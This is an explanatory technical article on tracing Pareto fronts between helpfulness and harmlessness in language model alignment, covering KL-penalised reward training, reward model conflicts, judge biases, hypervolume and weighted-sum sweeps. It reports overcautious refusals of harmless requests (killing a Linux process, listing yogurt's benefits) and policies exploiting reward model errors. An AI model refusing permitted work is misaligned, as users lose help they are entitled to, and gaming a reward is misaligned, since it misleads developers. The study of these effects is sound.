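# Pareto fronts in language model alignment: tracing tradeoffs between behaviours and testing whether they are fixed

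## What a tradeoff curve is and what it would mean for it to be fixed

Alignment training adjusts a large language model so that its answers come closer to what developers and users want. They usually want several things, such as useful answers, refusals of dangerous requests, accuracy and brevity, and training that improves a model on one of these often makes it worse on another. If each model is plotted as a point, with one score per axis, the tradeoff curve runs through the attainable points where no score can be improved without worsening another. This curve is also called a Pareto front, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto.

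A developer might have two versions of a chatbot, one cautious and one permissive. The cautious version refuses too much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces a typical failure of early chat models, in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) and the model replies that it cannot advise on harming processes or any other living being. The permissive version explains the command, but it will also help plan a bank robbery. The developer wants to know whether a third version could answer harmless requests as well as the permissive one and refuse harmful ones as reliably as the cautious one, or whether improving one behaviour must worsen the other.

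### Policies, rewards and the cost of moving

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y and then samples one. A model viewed this way is called a policy, written π(y | x).

A reward model is a second model that scores responses for one quality, such as helpfulness. Developers usually train it on comparisons. People, or another AI system, look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns scores whose differences predict those picks. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early report from the AI company Anthropic, use the standard form:

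$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%.

Training then raises the reward that the policy's responses earn on average. Pushed too far, this goes wrong, because the reward model only approximates what people want and some responses score well while reading badly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from which fine-tuning started, the reference model, and penalise the policy for departing from it. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

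$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

It is zero when the two models have identical probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours responses that were unlikely under the reference model. The training objective is the average reward minus β times this quantity, where β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The best policy for that objective has an exact formula, which Lambert derives:

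$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see what β does, suppose the reference model chooses between two responses with equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy picks the good response 73% of the time, at a KL of about 0.11. Halving β raises that to 88%, but the KL triples to about 0.33. The further the policy moves from the reference model, the more KL it takes to gain the same amount of reward.

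Developers have several ways of doing the training itself:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce example responses, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates responses, a reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones likelier in deliberately small steps.
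- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant that compares each response with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model and adjusts the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way of running any of these: the original model stays frozen and only a small set of added parameters, an adapter, changes.

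### Dominance and the front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of attainable score combinations that no other attainable combination dominates.

Suppose the cautious chatbot answers 70% of harmless requests and refuses 98% of harmful ones, while the permissive one answers 97% and refuses 75%. Neither dominates the other. A third version that scored 97% and 98% would dominate both, and the developer would no longer have to choose between them. A version that scored 90% on both measures would dominate neither, but it would still give the developer a compromise that was not available before. The developer could already get intermediate scores by sending each request at random to one of the two original chatbots. However, a mixture that answered 90% of harmless requests would refuse only about 81% of harmful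 ones.

The front depends on what counts as attainable. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines it over Π, the set of all possible and allowed policies. Enlarging Π can move the front outward. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same plotted curve is fixed and both be right, because each has a different set of policies in mind.

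### From reservoirs to chatbots

Tradeoff curves were studied long before language models. Engineers who manage a reservoir want hydroelectric power, water for irrigation and a low risk of floods, but they cannot get the best of all three at once. Multi-objective optimisation developed around problems like this, and work on sequential decisions with several goals goes back at least to a 1982 paper by White. Hayes and colleagues object to a common shortcut, in which engineers combine all the goals into one reward, train, and adjust the reward until the behaviour seems acceptable. Their example is a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. A 2012 study trained a controller on a single combined reward and got acceptable results. A year later, a second study tried several ways of combining the two goals and found better controllers. A single training run can therefore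 produce an acceptable compromise without showing that it is well inside the front.

Language model developers met the problem as soon as they tried to build general assistants. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and they expected the best behaviour to involve a compromise between the three. A few months later Bai and colleagues measured the conflict using two sets of human judgements. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

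The researchers then trained reward models on mixtures of the two sets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. A reward model trained on only one kind of judgement scored far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on the other kind. This would fit a simple explanation in which refusals tend to win harmlessness comparisons and lose helpfulness ones, so that a rule learned from one set favours the wrong response on the other. Training on both kinds largely fixed this, and larger models lost less accuracy from the mixing. When errors on harmlessness counted ten times as heavily, a model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while one with 52 billion lost only 1.5%.

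The policies showed the tension too. Early in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this partly to how they had gathered the data. Because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response, the data showed what to avoid but contained almost no examples of a good reply to a bad request. A policy could get a very high harmlessness score just by refusing. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The project produced two kinds of model much like the developer's pair, one trained on helpfulness alone and one on both qualities. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same company, describes the model trained on both as significantly more harmless.

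So even in the first careful measurement of this tradeoff, a choice about labelling was a cause of it. Refusals like the Linux one have since become less prominent, and Lambert says the accepted remedy is to change the training data.

### Three curves under one name

Researchers use "Pareto front" for at least three things. The task front is the best that any system could do on the two scores. The base-model front is the best attainable from one starting model while staying within a given KL divergence of it. The base model here is the model from which alignment training begins, so it is also the reference model. The traced front consists of the undominated points that one training procedure actually produced. When measured on the same scores and within the same KL limit, the traced front can lie on or inside the base-model front, which can lie on or inside the task front.

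If a tradeoff belongs to the task front, no better model or training method will remove it. Some conflicts do look like this. Askell and colleagues separate conflicts within one person's interests, such as when an honest answer hurts the listener's feelings, from conflicts between people, such as when one person wants help building a bomb to use on others. They suggest that the first kind may be superficial, since helping someone, properly understood, already includes not harming them. But if answering the bomb request raises the helpfulness score and lowers the harmlessness score, the conflict is built into the scoring.

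Much of the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness disappears if helpfulness is scored only on harmless requests and harmlessness only on harmful ones. A system that could always tell the two apart would then get the top score on both. The tradeoff remains for requests that look identical whoever sends them. Suppose 100 people type the same question, 95 with innocent purposes and 5 without. A system that sees only the text, and can only answer or refuse, must treat them all alike. If it answers with probability q, it serves 95q of the innocent users on average and turns away 5(1 − q) of the others. Greater intelligence can't move the line traced by varying q, but knowing more about the user could, and so could a reply that helps only the innocent users.

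For the base-model front, "fixed" means only that no better algorithm could get more out of this model unless the developer also accepts a larger KL or starts from a different model. The definition needs the KL limit because a language model normally gives every string of text some probability, however small. Without the limit, the formula for π* could select even an absurdly unlikely response, and the base-model front would merge with the task front. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) observes that new methods keep pushing the measured frontier of reward against KL outward, while the true limit generally stays unknown. The paper shows how to estimate that limit for a given reward from the base model's own responses, and in its tests PPO and GRPO fell short of the estimated limit. The estimate is for an ideal policy that can assign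 any probabilities, and a real network may not be able to match it.

Models are often well below the limit. Lambert cites OLMoE, a small open model whose developers released a second version after changing almost nothing but the later stages of training. Its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. These scores measure capability rather than the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness, but they show that results from a first attempt at those later stages can greatly understate what a base model allows.

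Nearly every curve in a published plot is a traced front. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) say so directly in *Rewarded soups*, a paper on averaging the weights of specialised models. They point out that better initial weights, algorithms, data or settings could all improve the results, so in real applications the true front is unknown and has to be defined relative to a training procedure. They therefore compare their method with its rival while holding everything else constant. This is a sound way to compare the two, but it cannot show how far either is from the limit.

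Other experiments support this remark. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) trained the same model, Qwen, with SFT and with DPO to express one value less, and plotted the intended change against the side effects on other values. The six checkpoints from each run formed a separate front for each method, in a different region of the plot. An even smaller change to training can also change the front. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained models to follow a requested balance between two goals and varied only how often each balance came up during training. Concentrating on roughly even balances worked for harmlessness against helpfulness. For humour against helpfulness, it made the front collapse, and training on more lopsided balances recovered it.

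A traced front therefore shows, up to measurement error, that the combinations of scores on it are attainable, because some model attained each one. It doesn't show that combinations beyond it are unattainable, only that this procedure did not reach them. Even a mathematical guarantee that training has converged does not necessarily rule out better combinations. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) presents a training method that provably converges to a Pareto-critical point, a setting of the parameters from which no small step improves every objective at once. The paper is explicit that a distant setting might still be better on all of them.

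*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness fell along one downward line across all its training configurations (R² = 0.77). Even training for both at once only produced another point on that line. But some of the models that had supplied the training data scored high on both, often by using the tools to gather information and then offering the user clear options without acting. The line is therefore not the task front. It could still be the limit of the base model, since the models that scored well were not the ones being trained, but their strategy is so simple that the limit more likely came from the training.

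## Choosing the two scores and reading the plot

The shape of a traced front depends on the two scores chosen as well as on the models. The same models can show a steep tradeoff on one pair of scores and none on another pair with similar names.

### What can go on each axis

Most axes carry a learned reward, a judge's rating or a checkable outcome.

A learned reward is the number a reward model assigns to each response. It is easy to obtain, since the developer often already has a reward model from training. The number has no natural unit or zero, so a reward of 1.3 can only be interpreted by comparing it with the rewards of other responses.

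A judge is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions to rate a response or pick the better of two. The instructions can describe almost any quality, so their wording partly determines what the judge measures.

Some scores measure how often a checkable event happens, such as a maths answer matching the key, the model refusing a harmless request, or the model giving a harmful reply. These rates are easy to interpret, and experiments on answer length and accuracy in reasoning models can use such measures for both axes. Harmful replies are less clear-cut, because a person or a judge model still has to decide what counts as harmful. Simple rates can also miss failures, as when a refusal rate on harmless requests treats a useless answer as a success.

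### How the measures can create or hide a tradeoff

In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the harmlessness score itself created a conflict with helpfulness. They trained models on HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When the requested balance leaned heavily towards harmlessness, the models refused even to list the health benefits of yogurt, a request they could have answered both helpfully and harmlessly. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a second harmlessness scorer, not used in training, penalised them.

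Lee and colleagues consider another dataset, BeaverTails, a cleaner test because its prompts are genuinely harmful and refusing is correct. But one of their BeaverTails examples is a question about which animals one can hunt for fun, which the model also refuses to answer at full harmlessness.

They also describe a check that a developer can run before any training, which is to score a batch of ordinary responses with both reward models and count how often the two rank a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated scores would agree 50% of the time. The harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on only 26% of pairs, so the response that scored higher on one usually scored lower on the other. Two scores for summaries, one for quality and one for faithfulness to the original, agreed on 44%, and there was little tradeoff to trace. Low agreement is a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether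 the two qualities conflict or only the two reward models do.

If a helpfulness score also rewards safety, it hides a tradeoff between the two, because a safer model gains on both axes. To avoid this, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* removed every reference to safety from its helpfulness instructions.

Answer length often distorts scores. If a judge gives long answers higher scores, a model trained to be brief will lose helpfulness points even when it leaves out nothing useful. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers into pairs that differed mainly in wordiness, and found that reward models and judges preferred the wordier one 60.1% of the time. They ran the same test for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Averaged over all five features, the models' choices differed from those of the majority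 of human raters in 39.4% of cases.

Length bias varies widely between judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, padded answers to nearly three times their length without adding content, then scored each judge by the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. An unbiased judge would score zero. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, but GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. With only 50 pairs, the two negative scores could be noise. Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with scores as high as +0.76.

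Some newer tests find much less length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges, though it warns against generalising from one set of instructions and one way of measuring length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no bias in five judges from 2026 on the plain verbosity test, but found one in all five on a variant that pads the better answer. Some recent judges may penalise padding. A developer therefore has to test the exact judge and instructions that will produce the scores for the axis.

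Human raters are biased too. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue, found a length bias of 12.9% in people and 17.3% in judge models. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a clinical study, found that preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to score worse on the ratings that mattered most for safety. If a developer plotted preference against clinical safety, length could account for part of the tradeoff.

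### Conflict inside reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the conflict in the reward models themselves. They took six base models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and trained each separately on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, the harmlessness comparisons, and both. With three random seeds for each combination, this produced 54 reward models, which they tested on public benchmarks. In the four tests below, a reward model is right when it gives the better of two responses the higher score, so guessing would get 50%.

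| Average accuracy | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should respond | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| AlpacaEval Easy | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

XSTest mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that contain alarming words. AlpacaEval Easy pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's. In LLMBar Neighbor, the worse answer may read well but responds to a similar prompt instead of the one given.

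In the XSTest rows, the helpfulness-trained models nearly always favour answering and the harmlessness-trained models nearly always favour refusing, so the two groups would sit in opposite corners of a plot with one row per axis. Averaging the rows, with equal weight on the two kinds of request, hides this difference. The helpfulness-trained models average 51% and the harmlessness-trained models 52%, both about what guessing would give.

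Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that models trained on both goals often do worse than the specialists. This is true on individual tests, but on XSTest the combined models are a much better compromise than a mixture of the two specialists. A random mixture that matched the combined models' 86% on dangerous requests would score only about 18% on harmless ones, while the combined models score 64%.

The study's summary measure, retention, also makes the loss look larger than it is. It takes the items that at least one specialist gets right and gives the share that the combined model also gets right. Retention averages 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. But two specialists with opposite habits will between them get nearly everything right, some of it by luck, so retention ends up close to plain accuracy, which was 61% for the combined models on the harmlessness tests.

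Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict among the models' neurons, the individual units of the network. The sets of most active neurons in the two specialists overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random choices. Switching off the shared neurons in the combined models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off neurons that belonged to only one set lowered it by about a point at most. They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the combined model. On harmlessness tests, the two specialists' activity tended to shift its accuracy in opposite directions. This pattern hardly appeared on helpfulness tests, so the evidence that the goals compete for the same neurons comes mainly from the harmlessness tests.

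The LLMBar result is odd because models trained on harmlessness judged helpfulness better than models trained on helpfulness. This also held on all four of LLMBar's adversarial sets, where the harmlessness-trained models scored 64% to 74% and the helpfulness-trained models scored 21% to 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to fool with answers that only look helpful.

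The harmlessness-trained models may instead have learned to score full, eager answers low. This would help them on the LLMBar pairs designed as traps, even if they couldn't tell which answer was better, and hurt them on AlpacaEval, where they preferred the weak model's answer in about four out of five pairs. On LLMBar's natural pairs, which were not designed as traps, they fell to 44% and the helpfulness-trained models rose to 61%. These results fit a general bias against full, eager answers better than they fit robustness, though both could contribute.

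The choice of helpfulness test can decide whether a plot shows a tradeoff. Plotting XSTest refusals against AlpacaEval shows a steep tradeoff between the two specialists. When LLMBar Neighbor replaces AlpacaEval, the harmlessness specialist scores higher on both axes, with 98.7% on XSTest refusals and 74.3% on LLMBar Neighbor, compared with 11.5% and 23.5% for the other specialist.

These models are small and only score responses, but many published plots use models like them for their axes. Lee and colleagues used GPT-2 reward models trained on the same two halves of HH-RLHF, and Tanwar and Atanasova count more than 500 public reward models trained on that dataset. A policy can still raise its score on such a harmlessness axis just by refusing more.

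### Area, span and reversals

On a plot where higher is better on both axes, good models lie towards the top right. The usual way to reduce a front to one number is hypervolume, the area of score combinations that the models dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. Take three models that score (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9), with the reference point at (0, 0). Each model dominates the rectangle between itself and the reference point. To count the overlaps only once, cut the combined shape into vertical strips:

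$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48$$

Now add a fourth model at (0.7, 0.65). It dominates the middle one, and the area grows:

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.545$$

Hypervolume is a single number and can't fully describe a curve, though. A single model at (0.7, 0.69) has a hypervolume of 0.483, slightly more than the original three models, but it gives the developer no choice of balance between the two scores. It therefore helps to report the span too, which is how far each score can be moved. The three models span 0.7 on each axis, and the single model spans zero.

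The reference point can change which front has the larger hypervolume. Measured from (0, 0), the single model at (0.6, 0.6) beats the two extreme models together, by 0.36 to 0.32. Measured from (−1, −1), the two extremes win by 3.12 to 2.56, because a very high score on either axis adds more area when the reference point is far away. Learned rewards have no obvious zero, as percentages do, so researchers have to choose a reference point. Lee and colleagues take the lowest score that any compared method reached on each axis and go a tenth of the range below it. Adding one bad method to their comparison could therefore change every method's hypervolume. *APEX* (2026), a paper on image generation, uses the starting model's scores as the reference point in its main results, so that the hypervolume measures the gain from training. Hypervolumes from papers with different reference points aren't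 comparable, and a ranking that changes under a second reasonable reference point is weak evidence that one front is better.

A front can look good even when the control meant to move the model along it works badly. A reversal occurs when raising the weight on a quality lowers its score. Plotting only the undominated points can hide reversals, so the developer should plot every setting and join the points in order of weight. *Where Paths Split* (2026), which adjusts how models reason about moral questions, measures how often moving to the next higher setting lowers the score. Its method reduced this to 0.6% of steps on a Llama model, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the setting had no effect and the scores were pure noise.

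### Noise and a second scorer

Small reversals and bumps in a front may come from the sample of prompts. If a model answers 90% of 400 harmless requests, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 87% to 93%. Selecting the best points adds to the error. If ten models all have a true rate of 90%, the highest score among them will be about 92% on average, by luck alone, and the model with that score ends up on the front. Testing the selected models again on fresh prompts removes this advantage.

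Results also vary between training runs. Lee and colleagues trained with five random seeds. On BeaverTails, their method's hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness was 10.59, with a standard deviation of 0.22, clearly ahead of the best rival method's 9.48. They also rank their method first on summaries, but the scores there were 1.478 and 1.470, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so the two methods are tied.

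More prompts and seeds won't help if the scorer is wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, when a model is trained against a fixed reward model, the reward score usually keeps rising, while people's preference for the responses rises for a time and then often falls. A front plotted with the training reward can therefore keep moving outward after the models have started to get worse.

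The remedy is to evaluate with a scorer that training didn't use. When Lee and colleagues did this, their own method stayed ahead, but the front of a rival method that trains models to hit target reward values fell far inside the others. With the new scorers, every method also got worse on both axes at the end of the HH-RLHF front where harmlessness had the most weight, because the models were refusing questions like the one about yogurt.

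A second scorer helps less if it learned from the same data. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were all trained on one collection of comparisons. In a sample of those comparisons, when only one of the two answers used list formatting, human raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. Any of the four models could have learned the same bias towards lists, so none would be a good check on another.

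## Tracing the curve by training at different reward weights

The most direct way to trace a front between two goals is to combine their rewards into a weighted sum and train a separate model to maximise it at each of several weightings. Researchers often use this as the standard for methods that need less compute to match, because it optimises each point on the curve directly.

Let r₁ be the reward for helpfulness, r₂ the reward for safety and w the reward weight. Each model in the sweep maximises

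$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\,w\,r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_2(x,y)\,\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of weights, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. For each weight, train a fresh copy of the reference model on the objective above.
3. Score every trained model on both axes, using new prompts and preferably a scorer that played no part in training.
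4. Plot all the models in order of weight and mark the undominated ones.

### The best policy at each weight

A weighted sum of two rewards is itself a reward, so the exact formula for the best policy still applies. Write r_w for w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂. Then

$$\pi^*_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r_w(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

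$$r_w(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Putting this expression into the objective, for a single prompt, turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_w)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*_w, so π*_w is the unique best policy.

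The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward. A good response that the reference model rarely gives therefore starts at a disadvantage.

The formula also connects the models in a sweep. If π₁ and π₀ are the best policies for helpfulness alone and safety alone, with the same β, then the best policy at weight w is proportional to π₁ʷ·π₀¹⁻ʷ, a weighted geometric mean of the two. A response is therefore likely in the middle of the sweep if neither π₁ nor π₀ has lowered its probability too far.

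### One prompt and three responses

Suppose a user asks a question that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, and the model can respond in only three ways. Refusing scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Complying in full scores 1 and 0. A partial answer that explains the general idea but leaves out the dangerous details scores 0.7 and 0.9.

This example uses two reference models and β = 0.25. Base 1 refuses with probability 0.45, complies with probability 0.50 and gives the partial answer with probability 0.05. Base 2 refuses with probability 0.35, complies with probability 0.35 and gives the partial answer with probability 0.30.

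At equal weights, the combined rewards are 0.5 for refusing, 0.5 for complying and 0.8 for the partial answer. Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives factors of 7.39, 7.39 and 24.5. Multiplying these by Base 1's starting probabilities gives 3.33, 3.69 and 1.23, and dividing by their total gives new probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%. Average helpfulness is then 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.15, or about 0.55, and average safety is about 0.54. For Base 2, the same calculation gives the partial answer a probability of 59%, with average helpfulness of 0.62 and average safety of 0.73.

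The table gives the results at five weights, with the KL divergence from the reference model.

| Weight on helpfulness | Base 1: helpful, safe | Base 1: KL | Base 2: helpful, safe | Base 2: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07, 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.26, 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.20, 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.43, 0.89 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.62, 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.88, 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.80, 0.46 | 0.22 |
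| 1 | 0.98, 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.92, 0.20 | 0.51 |

The rewards, weights, β and algorithm are the same for both models. The formula gives the exact optimum, so a better optimiser couldn't close the gap at this β. The curve moved only because the reference probabilities changed.

A response that scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety was available, but Base 1's curve makes the tradeoff look hard. Choosing at random between its two end models would average 0.52 for helpfulness and 0.51 for safety, and training at equal weights improves on this by only about 0.03 on each axis. For Base 2, training at equal weights beats the random mixture by 0.02 on helpfulness and 0.16 on safety.

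When trained on helpfulness alone, though, Base 2 reaches only 0.92, compared with 0.98 for Base 1. The partial answer keeps some of the probability that would otherwise go to full compliance.

### KL as a third axis

The table shows that the KL varies across the sweep even though β is fixed. Base 1 moves a long way from its starting point at either end of the sweep, but hardly moves in the middle. At equal weights, refusing and complying have the same combined reward, so training doesn't favour either. The only response with a higher combined reward is one that Base 1 rarely gives, and making it much more likely would add a KL penalty larger than the gain in reward.

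The developer is trading off three quantities: helpfulness, safety and KL. The possible compromises form a surface, and each combination of w and β gives one point on it. A sweep at fixed β follows a single line across that surface. If the developer lowers β to 0.12 at equal weights, Base 1 reaches 0.59 for helpfulness and 0.64 for safety, both better than at the point in the table. Its KL is then 0.53, still lower than at either end of the original sweep.

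One curve may look better than another only because its models have a higher KL. At equal weights, Base 2 has a KL of 0.18 and Base 1 has only 0.07. Lowering Base 1's β to about 0.18 makes the KLs roughly equal, but Base 1 still reaches only 0.56 and 0.57, so the difference in KL doesn't explain most of the gap.

As β approaches zero at equal weights, both models give the partial answer every time and reach 0.7 and 0.9. This takes a KL of log 20, or about 3.0, for Base 1, and about 1.2 for Base 2. In this example, the reference model affects only how much KL the good compromise requires. With learned rewards, though, a low β also makes it easier for the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

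To trace the base-model front for a given KL limit, a developer has to adjust β separately at each reward weight until the model reaches the limit.

### Training from preference pairs

Running reinforcement learning at every weight takes a lot of compute and can be unstable. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which extends DPO to the same objective so that the policy can learn from preference pairs instead.

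MODPO needs preference pairs for one quality, say helpfulness, and a reward model for the other. It starts from the expression for r_w above and solves it for the helpfulness reward:

$$r_1(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{w}\log\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1-w}{w}\,r_2(x,y) + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

People's choices depend on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Let Δ be how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of response A than that of response B, relative to the reference model. The predicted chance that people find A more helpful is then

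$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w}\,\Delta - \frac{1-w}{w}\left[r_2(x,A) - r_2(x,B)\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the recorded choices. At w = 1 the safety term disappears and the method is ordinary DPO.

In the three-response example, complying beats refusing by 1 point on helpfulness, so people should pick it 73% of the time. Ordinary DPO fits this by raising Δ to 1/β, which is 4, and so multiplies the odds of complying over refusing by about 55. MODPO at equal weights also includes the 1 point that complying loses on safety. This safety term adds 1 inside the brackets, which is enough to produce the 73%, so Δ stays at zero. The exact formula also leaves the ratio of refusing to complying unchanged at equal weights.

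Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with reinforcement learning on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails. To have a known target, they used two existing reward models both to simulate the human judgements and to score the trained models. With β at 0.1 and at 0.5, MODPO's front was at least as good as reinforcement learning's. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, and reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because it easily learns to refuse, which earns a high harmlessness score.

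They also treated KL as an extra objective. At β = 0.1 the two methods used KL equally efficiently. At β = 0.5 MODPO led more clearly on reward but also used somewhat more KL, so part of that lead may come from moving further from the reference model.

Each MODPO model took 4.0 GPU hours to train, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. On a second task, answering questions from a given text, MODPO took 9.4 hours and reinforcement learning took 34.0. Zhou and colleagues tested checkpoints throughout training but plotted only those that landed on a front, which weakens the plots because it favours lucky scores and can hide reversals.

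### When a weighted sum can reach the whole front

A sweep over every weight can still miss part of the front, depending on the shape of the attainable set (the score combinations that some allowed policy can produce).

If a developer can choose at random between two policies for each request, the average scores can fall anywhere on the straight line between the two policies' scores. The set of attainable scores is therefore convex, meaning it contains the line between any two of its points. So at any point on the front, a straight line can touch the set without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives a weight for which the point is optimal.

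Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that, when policies may randomise and the sets of situations and actions are finite, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the rewards with positive weights. Their proof also shows that the attainable set has flat sides. Without a KL penalty, the front in the three-response example consists of two straight lines, from (0, 1) to (0.7, 0.9) and from there to (1, 0). Every weight between 0.125 and 0.75 selects the partial answer. All the points inside each line are optimal at the same weight, so changing the weight can't choose between them.

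The KL penalty removes these ties. Average reward is linear in the response probabilities and KL is strictly convex in them, so each weight has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly with the weight. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) uses the term hidden convexity for problems like this, where the objective may not be convex in its original variables but becomes convex when written in terms of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Under the paper's conditions, the sweep reaches the whole front. However, the KL penalty is subtracted from each score, so this is the front of the penalised scores, not of the two rewards alone.

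These guarantees can fail when the policy has to be deterministic, as when a developer makes the model always pick the most likely next token. Suppose the partial answer in the example scored only 0.4 on both axes. No weight would select it, because its combined score would always be 0.4, while the better of refusing and complying would score at least 0.5. A model that can randomise does better by refusing half the time and complying half the time, which averages 0.5 on both axes. A deterministic model can't do this, so nothing dominates the partial answer and it belongs on the front, but it can't be found by sweeping the weights.

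Average scores aren't enough to decide which model is better in practice. A developer might reasonably prefer a model that always gives a weak answer over one that fully complies with half of dangerous requests.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that optimizing weighted sums of the objectives and mixing the resulting policies is enough in most settings. The exception is when the developer wants several policies to choose from, every policy must be deterministic, and users' preferences can't be expressed as a weighted sum.

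Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger objection in *ParetoHqD*, arguing that weighted sums are unsuitable for alignment because the front may curve inwards, in which case only its end points ever maximise the sum. Their method selects individual responses from a fixed dataset and trains on them. The objection applies to that selection because each choice is deterministic, but it applies less to the average scores of a model that samples its responses.

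They also point out that very different responses can have the same weighted score, as refusing and complying do at equal weights in the example. To avoid this, they represent each preference as a line from the best score on both axes towards a chosen compromise, and train on high-scoring responses close to that line.

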